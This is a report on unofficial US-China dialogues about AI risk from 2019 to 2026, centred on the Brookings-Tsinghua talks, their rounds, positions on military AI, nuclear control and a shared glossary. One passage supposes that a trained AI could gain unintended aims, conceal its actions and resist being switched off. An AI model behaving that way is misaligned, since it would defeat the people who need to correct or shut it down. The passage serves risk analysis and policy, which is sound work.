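# Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI risk, 2019 to 2026

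## What unofficial dialogue is and how its influence can be judged

Since 2019, Americans and Chinese have met outside government channels to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They include former officials, retired military officers, scholars, scientists and people from some AI companies. They cannot commit their governments to anything, and most of the meetings are closed. The main series are the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, retired officers' talks on testing and limiting military AI, scientists' meetings on losing control of advanced AI, private talks involving AI companies and associates of the late Henry Kissinger, and the digital economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

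Governments have since taken up some of the same subjects. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and President Donald Trump and Xi reached further agreements on AI in 2026. Some participants in unofficial dialogues believe their meetings helped make this possible. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has joined dialogues on military AI, credits the nuclear statement to years of quiet unofficial talks. He may be right, but such claims are hard to verify because closed meetings leave few public records and the people who know most about a dialogue's results usually have a stake in its success.

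### The three tracks

Diplomats and scholars classify these contacts by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks among people who hold no government post, such as former officials, scholars and scientists. Track 1.5 means talks between serving officials and outside experts. The officials usually attend in a private capacity, which frees them to say things they could not say in a formal negotiation. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) uses much the same scheme in a study of the wars in Yemen and Syria, and *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) applies it to American and Chinese talks on AI. People often use "Track Two" more loosely, for any meeting short of a formal negotiation, including some that officials attend.

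The term "track two" dates from 1981, when Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and his co-author William Davidson used it in the magazine *Foreign Policy* to distinguish unofficial efforts from official diplomacy, or track one. In *Track Two Diplomacy*, Montville (2006) repeats a caution he first gave in 1987, that such talks are "in no way a substitute" for official relations.

Before the practice had its name, John Burton, a scholar and former senior Australian diplomat, began running workshops in the mid-1960s for people from opposing sides of a conflict. According to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), a short history from CIPS, a research centre in Ottawa, Burton thought it useless to invite officials because they come to defend positions. He wanted "influentials", people close enough to power to carry ideas back but free to think beyond current policy, and organisers still invite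 roughly the same kind of people.

Peter Jones, a scholar at the University of Ottawa, doubts that anyone can define the practice much more tightly than this, since no two processes are alike. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, also regrets the word "diplomacy", because diplomats officially represent their countries and Track II participants do not.

### Cold War precedents

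The model for unofficial dialogue came from two series of meetings between Soviet and Western citizens. The older series began in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists met to discuss the threat from thermonuclear weapons. They included seven from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. The businessman Cyrus Eaton, who was born in Pugwash, hosted them and paid for much of the early work. Everyone attended as an individual, a rule the Pugwash Conferences have kept since.

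The Dartmouth Conference, started by *Saturday Review* editor Norman Cousins, followed in 1960. It is the longest continuous bilateral dialogue between Americans and Russians, according to *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015). The first Soviet delegation of ten included a composer, a playwright and a film director. The American delegation was closer to power. It included George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who both had jobs in John F. Kennedy's White House within three months.

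Pugwash's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, lists six arms control agreements that the meetings helped lay the groundwork for, from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Each of these claims needs to be examined separately, as the test ban shows. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed boxes of instruments that would record seismic activity remotely so that neither side had to trust the other's word about nuclear tests. British Pugwash (2025) credits that meeting and the discussions that followed it with influencing the treaty. But the boxes were meant to detect underground tests, and the treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not include the black box idea, so if the meeting helped, it did so by showing that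 the two sides could work together on verification.

### How a round works

Normally, a host institution on each side picks a delegation for the round and agrees on an agenda with its counterpart. Pugwash workshops bring together 20 to 50 people. The delegations may meet in either country or in a third one, which offers neutral ground when relations are bad. Charitable foundations often pay. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) describes an early round in unusual detail. The participants discussed five broad topics in private for a week, and Ford Foundation money covered the American participants and the costs of the meeting. No news stories appeared. A few days after the Soviet delegation had left, the participants released a joint statement saying mainly that the talks had been useful and should continue. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* noted at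 the time that when the conference returned to the same campus in 1984 for its fourteenth round, the talks were still off the record and the press still stayed away.

Many dialogues now follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy who joined several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't feel they have to reach a consensus that would become public. Because of the rule, however, outsiders rarely learn who proposed what or who objected.

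A further difficulty with talks about AI is that a careless technical conversation could help the other side. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes the danger of spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems from the danger of revealing how capable one's own country or company already is. The brief recommends subjects that avoid both, such as lessons from regulation, how catastrophic accidents could happen, and "red lines", meaning capabilities or uses of AI that the parties agree no one should develop or allow.

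Organisers and participants vary in what they tell governments before and after a round. The organisers of the first Dartmouth meeting planned it with the State Department. American organisers have a legal reason to be careful, since the Logan Act of 1799 forbids citizens without authority from dealing with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Moscow tried, with mixed success, to direct its Pugwash delegates as well as monitor them. After a round, participants may brief officials or send them a paper, though officials do not always welcome this. George Shultz, Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, recalls in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he more than once had foreign governments told that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative.

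Organisers therefore face a trade-off that scholars call the autonomy dilemma. People close to government can carry ideas into it, but they are also more likely to repeat its positions and avoid topics it does not want discussed. *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (Carson, 2012) reviews the research on this dilemma and finds no solution without drawbacks.

### Why officials use unofficial talks

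Deniability is the obvious attraction of unofficial dialogue. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, says in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial groups can look for overlap between two countries' policies while both governments stay free to disown the result. He adds that officials don't have time to spend a hundred hours discussing a single issue or to write fifty-page studies of it, and they hope that outside experts will. A government can also learn from such meetings how the other side makes decisions and what it will not concede.

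The clearest American example comes from Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. Direct talks between the American and Chinese armed forces broke off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beran told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, including the level at which officers should meet and the topics they should discuss. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore military dialogue when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023.

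The informal stage was useful here because if Beijing had rejected a formal proposal, the failure would have been public or at least on record. A government can turn down a suggestion from a retired officer or a professor without consequence, and the other side can judge from the reaction whether a formal offer is worth making.

### Military AI and loss of control

Two risks come up throughout the dialogues. The first is military AI, which is software that identifies targets, steers drones, sorts intelligence or advises commanders. It includes autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, although the two governments define the term differently. The fear is more of an unintended war than of a deliberate attack. If an AI system misreads a radar track, or a drone strays and fires, the other side cannot tell whether a commander ordered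 it. If that side's own systems respond at machine speed, nobody may have time to find out. The stakes are highest in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to receive warnings, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders.

Much of the discussion is therefore about human control, the requirement that a person make and answer for a decision, above all the decision to use force. Most of the rest is about confidence-building measures, modest steps such as a notification or a shared definition that make it harder to misread the other side.

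Loss of control is a different problem, which can arise without a war. It means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Developers train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system with aims that they did not intend and have not noticed. A capable enough system might then conceal what it is doing or resist being switched off, since it could not pursue its aims while off. IAPS therefore suggests that the two sides compare ways of testing for abilities that would help an AI system evade oversight. Loss of control in one country could harm the other, so each has a reason to care about the other's safety practices even while they compete.

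The first unofficial talks were about military AI. They began in 2019, when both armed forces were adopting the technology and the two governments were still five years from holding a dedicated official dialogue about it. China had published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed at world leadership by 2030, and the Pentagon had opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, with Shanahan as its first director. Edelman describes the unofficial talks as resting on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

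The dialogues took longer to address loss of control in depth, partly because of who was invited. As late as June 2024, Xu and Sun, the latter a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), complained that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. Few scientists or industry people attended, and discussion of the technical side of AI safety suffered as a result.

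### Four tests of transfer

Scholars use "transfer" to mean the movement of an idea, a text or a person from an unofficial dialogue into government policy or official talks. Burton expected transfer to happen by itself because his participants knew the decision-makers and, he thought, good solutions would be obvious. Later practitioners found that it seldom did. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, a study of Israeli-Palestinian dialogues, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) reported that specialists shared beliefs about what makes transfer work, but that nobody had validated them. They also found that the specialists did little planning for transfer despite these beliefs.

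Proving a transfer is harder still. Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed 31 people involved in official and unofficial talks on Yemen and Syria, and several doubted that anyone could do it. One pointed out that an idea goes through so many versions that no one can say, at the end, that something happened because of Track II. Another made a simpler point: people outside the official talks do not see what goes on inside them. The two researchers recommend asking what passes across, to whom, and how. Those questions describe a transfer well enough, but they do not establish that one took place. For that, a claim of influence should meet four tests:

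1. The idea appeared in the dialogue before it appeared in government.
2. Identifiable people or texts carried it from the dialogue into government.
3. Officials who were in the room when the government took its decision confirm that it reached them and mattered.
4. No other source explains the decision as well.

Few cases pass all four tests, and even the most celebrated one does not. In the 1960s American scientists came to believe that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would make both countries less safe. If one side built a full defence, the other would build more warheads to overwhelm it. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation. The scientists pressed this argument on Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings that grew out of them.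 In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which sharply limited such defences.

Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* examines how much of this the meetings can explain, drawing largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The evidence is strongest that the meetings persuaded participants. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year, after informal meetings with Americans. The record is mixed on whether the argument originated at Pugwash. The Americans had worked it out beforehand, but many of the Soviet scientists became familiar with it at the meetings. Those scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, but there is very little direct evidence that they used it to make this case, and Soviet secrecy has left almost no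 official testimony.

The rival explanations are serious too. American officials made the same argument to Moscow before and during the formal negotiations. Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control success, and they may have concluded that missile defence would not work anyway, in which case they lost little by giving it up. Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' advice was crucial and that the leaders would have agreed without it, but still counts the case as a big win for Track II. A commenter on the study objected that these odds do not support such a confident label, which seems fair. Rani also chose the case because it looked like a success, so it is weak evidence of how often such meetings achieve anything.

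Beran's example is strong on confirmation, because she was a senior official at the time and describes the return to formal channels herself. It is weak on origin, because her "we" appears to mean the administration. If so, the ideas were the government's own, and it used a dialogue to see how the Chinese side would react. Her account also doesn't address rival explanations. Both leaders had their own reasons to restore the military channel by late 2023, and they might have done so without first testing ideas in a dialogue.

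## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The longest-running of the dialogues grew out of a special session on AI governance that CISS held in July 2019 at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, describes the dialogue's origin in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar transcript. After the session, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice minister of foreign affairs, whether the two countries' experts could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October.

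Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, dates the idea to about 2018. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had beaten the best human players, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole feared that each country would build up its military AI without knowing what the other intended, and that the two could end up in a war neither wanted. In his reading of nuclear history, useful norms began between the two superpowers and later spread to other countries, so he wanted to start with the US and China before trying any larger forum.

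Two private organisations paid for the meetings: the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Forrest has been an unusually visible donor. He opened the webinar, gave closing remarks at the twelfth round, and traces the project to a conversation with an unnamed "very senior leader". Berggruen's magazine, Noema, published the dialogue's first results, and its article *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* presented the project as an example of "a partnership of rivals".

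### The delegations

John Allen, the first head of the American delegation, was a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. Fu Ying led the Chinese side. Colin Kahl, Under Secretary of Defense for Policy under Biden, spoke at the eighth round in September 2023 and has headed the American delegation since about that time. All three closely fit Burton's description of "influentials".

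The teams below them have been fairly stable. *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) lists an early Chinese team under Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua. The team included the secretary-general of China's arms control association and two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. By 2021 the Chinese project lead was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, part of the Chinese armed forces. A 2024 list includes two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified."

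On the American side, Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs the China centre at Brookings, has led the project day to day. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of its war games. Michael Sellitto, who handles geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic, has taken part since at least 2023.

The dialogue was a little more official than the term "Track II" suggests. Zhu Qichao worked for a military university while he led the Chinese team, and Jackie Kerr, who co-moderated a session in 2024, worked for the Pentagon's National Defense University. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) says the two think tanks also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. This arrangement was close to Track 1.5 and gave ideas a route into both governments, which many dialogues can't show they had. But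 the summaries don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check which ideas they contained or who read them.

### Fourteen rounds

A 2022 CISS notice on the sixth round lists the dates of the first six rounds, and later notices and articles give most of the remaining dates.

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | Military AI, discussed in groups |
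| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Restricted zones, human supervision, training data, norms |
| 3 | October 2020 | Online | The same subjects, and crisis management |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | – |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Definitions, five escalation scenarios |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Autonomous weapons, testing standards |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and September 2023 | – | Terminology working group founded |
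| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terminology, drone swarms, language models |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms, AI companies, official talks, crisis simulation |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI, disinformation |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Risk terms and tiers, AI in command systems |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
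| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

In a notice posted at the time, CISS (2020) dated the third round to 26 and 27 October, but its later notices give 31 October. Attendance grew from a little over 20 in October 2021 to more than 40 in February 2026. Since the first round, every in-person meeting with a known location has been in a third country.

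### The first four questions

The teams kept their work confidential for more than a year. Fu and Allen published the first results in December 2020, after three day-long rounds of talks, in a pair of essays titled *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Allen lists four subjects.

The teams first asked whether AI-enabled weapons need special limits on what they may attack, and whether there should be "AI-free zones" where countries agree not to use them. They then discussed how human oversight and proportionate force might keep a clash from escalating. The third subject was training data. A weapon that recognises targets learns from labelled examples, so an enemy who corrupts the examples could teach it to mistake civilian objects for military ones. The teams asked whether countries should agree not to attack each other's training data in this way, and whether some kinds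 of data should never be used to train weapons. Last, they discussed what the two countries could do to build international norms.

Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos setting out its understanding of these topics. Meserole thinks the most useful memos dealt with the ways AI systems fail. He reasons that if Americans believe Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, and so won't build in safeguards, they have an excuse to cut corners themselves, and the same holds in reverse. A memo showing that the other side understands the problem removes that excuse. This is plausible, and it gave the participants an argument to use at home against people who wanted to rush. Meserole thinks they used it successfully, but he names no weapons programme that changed as a result.

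### What each side proposed

In her essay, Fu starts from the view that a worldwide ban on weapons that choose and kill human targets is out of reach and that the militarisation of AI is "all but inevitable". She therefore wants to apply existing international law and add restraints to it. The Chinese team's most concrete proposal was a five-level scale of weapon autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The scale is meant to work much like the levels that carmakers use for self-driving. Once people know how autonomous a weapon is, they can say what its human operator must do. Fu also wants a minimum threshold of human involvement, and rules for how armed forces collect, label and monitor training data.

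Some of this would be hard to apply. Fu writes that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Read literally, that would rule out every decision aid in service, since no software is cognizant of responsibility in the way a commander is. The scale would be hard to apply because an outsider can't tell by looking at a drone what level its software has reached.

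Allen's essay has no equivalent scale. He puts more weight on research into explainable AI (AI whose reasoning people can follow) and on testing and evaluation, and reports that the Chinese team agreed on both. He also argues that serious discussion of cybersecurity began only after countries had built and exploited a global network. In 2020 most AI-enabled weapons were still immature, and he thought armed forces would accept limits more readily before they had paid for the systems and written them into their plans.

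The two essays use the law differently, though neither lists disagreements. Fu begins with the UN Charter, which allows a country to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and says that force used in self-defence must match the seriousness of the attack. Allen pairs proportionality with distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians. That pairing points to the laws of war, where proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Fu worries about civilian harm too, so the difference is mostly one of emphasis. Still, the two rules set different requirements for a weapon, because Fu's concerns how much force a country uses overall, while Allen's must be met in each strike.

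The accounts of human oversight also differ. According to the CISS notice on the third round, from October 2020, participants agreed that there should "always" be human supervision throughout an AI system's autonomous decision-making. Two months later, Allen wrote that AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". His wording is looser because "appropriate" leaves each country to decide how much oversight is enough. It also echoes the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The CISS notice also records general agreement that the two countries should set up a crisis management mechanism for AI, an idea Allen's essay doesn't mention.

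A Chinese paper written a year later is franker about blame. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu, 2021), a CISS report on the militarisation of AI and possible cooperation, draws on the first five rounds. Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher on the Chinese team, noticed that the senior military and diplomatic participants kept showing concern about an unintended war, although that was not the main topic. He explains this concern through the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe and arm in response, but most of his examples are American. He objects that US officials promise to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions while the Air Force adds AI to the B-2, a nuclear-capable bomber. He also says that the US government has misread China's intentions. He proposes modest steps: official talks about military AI, an exchange of translated policy documents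 and a joint glossary.

### Scenarios and war games

By 2021 the teams had few public examples of AI in combat to discuss, and abstract discussion of "human control" could continue indefinitely, so they turned to hypothetical situations. According to CISS, at the fifth round they worked through five escalations involving autonomous systems and concluded that AI-enabled weapons need safeguards at every stage, from development to operation.

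In the sixth round, participants used such scenarios to look for rules on lethal autonomous weapons and for confidence-building measures. They decided that they would have to agree on rules of use before discussing the measures, which put the harder task first. They also noted that everyone accepts that force must comply with international law, but that difficulties arise when the two sides interpret compliance and decide who is accountable. Another session covered standards for testing AI systems before armed forces deploy them.

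The cases became more varied over time. Xiao and Zhu mention lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large language models that advise commanders in battle. CISS (2023) reports that at the Milan round the teams discussed mixed swarms of drones and ways to keep people from depending too heavily on algorithms.

Schneider told the webinar that the early exercises were simple written hypotheticals, though even the first set included AI and nuclear use. She never lets the players work out which country had the accident, so that nobody has to defend their own government. When the teams meet in person, she mixes Americans and Chinese on the same side, and they try to stop a mistake by an AI-enabled system from escalating a conventional war. The Americans write some of the scenarios and the Chinese write others, which Schneider found informative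 because each side's choice shows what it fears most.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who has played in the games, recalls that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping humans in the loop. That is encouraging, but the players were experts who had volunteered for a dialogue about restraint. Officers in a real crisis would have orders, less time and a rival whose motives they distrusted. Schneider says the games also revealed where the two teams misunderstood each other, and they are better evidence of that than of how officers would act.

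### The points of agreement reported in April 2024

On 5 April 2024, weeks before the first official talks on AI, Hass and Kahl published the fullest list of what the teams had agreed. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the experts shared four positions:

1. The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with customary and international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality.
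2. Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
3. Humans, and not AI-enabled systems, must keep control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.
4. The teams need a glossary of AI terms, so that each knows precisely what the other means.

This is a commentary on a think tank's website by two members of the American delegation. There is no signed joint text. Allen had said that the earlier results reflected the views of the experts involved and not necessarily those of their governments, and the same caution applies here.

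The Chinese account, published a day later, differs considerably. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report, describes consensus on the unpredictability of AI, biased algorithms and misuse by hackers and terrorists. It covers the work on terminology and scenarios at some length, and says both countries should develop AI cautiously. It does not list the nuclear principle or the rules on human oversight and international law among the dialogue's results. Xiao and Zhu, writing later that month, say only that both sides emphasised the important role of humans in crisis management.

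The four points are not equally well supported. Chinese and American accounts from 2020 both record the first two, in slightly different words, and both sides describe the glossary in detail. The published evidence for the nuclear point from before the presidents' statement is American. Kahl repeated the point at the webinar in January 2025, and none of the three members of the Chinese team on the panel objected, which is weak confirmation. CISS may simply have preferred to leave the point out because nuclear weapons are a more delicate subject for a Chinese university centre than for Brookings.

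Allen said both teams had affirmed three things in 2020: the point on law, the point on oversight, and the need for further dialogue. The nuclear principle therefore seems to have been added between December 2020 and April 2024. The idea was older than the dialogue. Zhu's report cites a public statement by Shanahan in September 2019, a month before the first round, that humans would keep control of American nuclear launch decisions.

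The wording is also narrow. A human can make the final decision to launch and still rely on AI for the warning, the list of targets and the estimate of how the enemy will respond.

### How participants judged their own work

The dialogue was most open in its January 2025 webinar, where the panel was fairly candid. Kahl said he was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the nuclear principle two months earlier, but he did not explain how the principle had reached them. Forrest credited the presidents' agreement to the dialogue's glossary, published the previous August, but offered no evidence for this.

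The participants themselves claimed less. Xiao believed the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts. She also counts as a success the community of 20 to 30 Chinese specialists who now meet between rounds and study military AI together. But she admitted that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited, and that each new set of sanctions made it harder to meet. Meserole credited the early promise of privacy and the dinners with helping the dialogue. The teams had met twice in person before the pandemic, and he thinks the personal relationships they formed helped them keep going through the online rounds.

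Schneider raised an imbalance that has lasted throughout the dialogue. The United States has published policies on military AI that participants can discuss, and she was still waiting for something comparable from China. This is a little unfair to China, which submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference in December 2021, though that paper is about how states in general should behave. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 gives instructions to the American armed forces and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Chinese participants had no public document of that kind to explain or defend.

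Lu drew a lesson from cybersecurity, where governments spent years agreeing on norms for responsible state behavior. Nobody could verify who had broken the norms, so they mostly gave countries a new way to accuse each other. He thinks talks on AI safety have a better chance because they are more technical and neither country wants to lose control of an AI system. Military AI, the teams' own subject, has the same verification problem as cybersecurity.

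The sharpest disagreement was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities in general. Hass had found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all. Lu said that he didn't expect current methods to produce it. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, offered two explanations for the gap. The first was that Chinese tradition treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, so the idea of a finished general intelligence seems odd. The second was that Chinese start-ups have less patient investors and must turn AI into products quickly. The commercial explanation is easier to believe. Xiao pointed out that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about AGI among themselves, which they would be unlikely to do if a shared philosophy had settled the matter.

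Schneider argues that whether leaders believe a system is AGI matters more than whether it is, because leaders who believe it will be more willing to let a machine make strategic decisions. This connects the dispute about AGI to the concern about war that began the dialogue.

### The turn to frontier AI

The agenda had begun to change before the webinar. According to CISS (2024), the Bali round in June 2024, a month after the official talks in Geneva, included a session on the prospects of AI companies, with Sellitto and Lu as speakers, and another on what the two governments should discuss. The experts wanted the official dialogue to examine security risks in more depth and include more technical exchange. In Venice that October, they discussed catastrophic risks from advanced AI, both in war and outside it, and held a session on disinformation, according to CISS (2024).

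The twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, covered both broad AI risks and military uses of AI. According to CISS (2025), Xiao and Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, led a discussion of more than 20 terms, including "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". Sellitto chaired a session on sorting AI risks into tiers by seriousness. The group then held a simulation of AI in command systems.

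Loss of control then became a prominent topic. In Dubai in November 2025, CISS reports, participants worked on the meaning of the term and ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The fourteenth round returned to the definition and, according to CISS (2026), also covered alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. Participants may have spent two rounds on the term partly because it has two meanings. An AI researcher thinks of a system that has escaped its operators, while a soldier is more likely to think of a battle that moves too fast for commanders.

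Two members of each delegation continued to write about military AI after mid-2025, in a set of essays called *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In her essay, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis starts with either a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI in a dangerous way. An AI-enabled platform then acts, the action causes harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI-enabled platforms that can also fail. Governments can't guard against every such crisis, so Sisson considers three ways they could set priorities. They could multiply each crisis's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which a type of system could cause trouble, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. She concedes that all three methods are imperfect and that there is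 no widely accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

In his reply, Kahl explains why agreements would be hard to enforce even if the two countries agreed on priorities. Arms control works poorly when inspectors can't tell military technology from civilian, and the same AI software may run on both military and civilian networks. A drone with AI also looks much like one without it. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference could expose secrets. Kahl therefore prefers steps that neither side would regret taking, including advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, a standard procedure for explaining accidents, a human decision before any weapon fires in routine encounters, and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and control.

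The two Chinese authors are less confident that such steps could come first. Sun Chenghao of CISS supports several similar measures but says that technical agreements will stay fragile without political trust. He also warns that human control can be a formality when an operator approves what the machine proposes with no real chance to intervene. Xiao goes further and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward." The delegations seem to disagree on this, since Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that mutual interest can sustain a dialogue without trust. If he is right, the two countries can begin with narrow measures now, whereas Xiao's view implies that those measures must wait for a better relationship or will not survive a bad one. The dialogue's history favours Edelman, since it continued through years of declining trust, but its participants only had to talk, while governments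 would be taking risks with their security.

### The CISS report of June 2026

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent picture of Chinese thinking in the dialogue. CISS gathered these five essays by members of its team after Trump and Xi agreed in May to start government talks on AI, and some of the essays include suggestions for those talks. The essays draw on the dialogue, but no American helped write them, so they are not a record of what the two sides agree on.

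In her essay, Xiao singles out cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI makes it easier to find software flaws and may give small groups abilities that once required a state laboratory. She is most worried about misinterpretation. As systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may not be able to tell a malfunction from an attack, and will be inclined to assume it was an attack. People have long had this fear about military AI, but it also applies to hospital networks and power grids. Edelman, of the American team, said in July that both countries worry about non-state actors using AI for hacking or biological weapons, and that Chinese contacts were among those who had raised the biological risk.

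Lu's essay compares the two countries' routes to AGI. He calls the American route "model-centric", because a few large companies use vast computing power and data to build ever better models while the government plans, funds basic research and regulates. China's official strategies aim to spread AI through industry and public services, with the state coordinating computing networks, data and places to apply the technology. They do not use the term AGI. Lu thinks the American way produces breakthroughs faster but risks committing everyone to one technical approach, while the Chinese way is steadier but hard to coordinate and less predictable. He leaves open whether AGI will arrive, but he now treats it as a strategic question for states. This is a noticeable change from the webinar, where he doubted whether current methods could achieve it.

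Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the essay on military applications. He says AI is already common at the tactical level, where it speeds up intelligence and targeting and where errors are usually limited. In larger operations it links sensors, commanders and weapons across a whole theatre, and the people in charge may not keep up with events. At the strategic level it might help one country find the other's nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its weapons to a first strike could then feel pressure to use them early. Qi's most useful point, on nuclear control, is that AI is entering many parts of the system that informs the person who decides whether to launch. The 2024 principle does not address this because it covers only the final decision.

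Dong writes about disinformation, which she says has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries. That is an odd claim from a member of this team, since the Venice round included a full session on the subject. She may mean that nothing came of it. She worries that a faked video can set off a diplomatic crisis within hours, while experts may need days or weeks to prove it false.

Qi also writes that Track II dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. In the next sentence, he calls for breaking through bureaucratic barriers so that the experts' ideas can enter military decision-making, which suggests he thinks few of those ideas have reached it.

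## Comparing American and Chinese definitions of military AI terms

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed in 2020 that AI-enabled weapons need human oversight, but they had not settled what counts as an autonomous weapon or as oversight. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl recalled that participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions. Dong, who joined the working group on terminology in September 2023, found that this was also true of "risk". Participants all wanted to manage the risks of AI, but none could say exactly which risks they meant, and some turned out to be existing cybersecurity risks that AI had made worse.

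In 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussions. She took this as a sign that China and the United States could do something similar for AI.

### How the teams made the glossary

At the Munich round in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons, lethality, human-machine interaction, and "autonomy and automation". According to Brookings, each team found the definitions its own government's agencies had published, and the two sides then compared them without trying to draft shared ones. This was sensible, since unofficial experts can report a government's existing definitions accurately but can't commit it to new ones.

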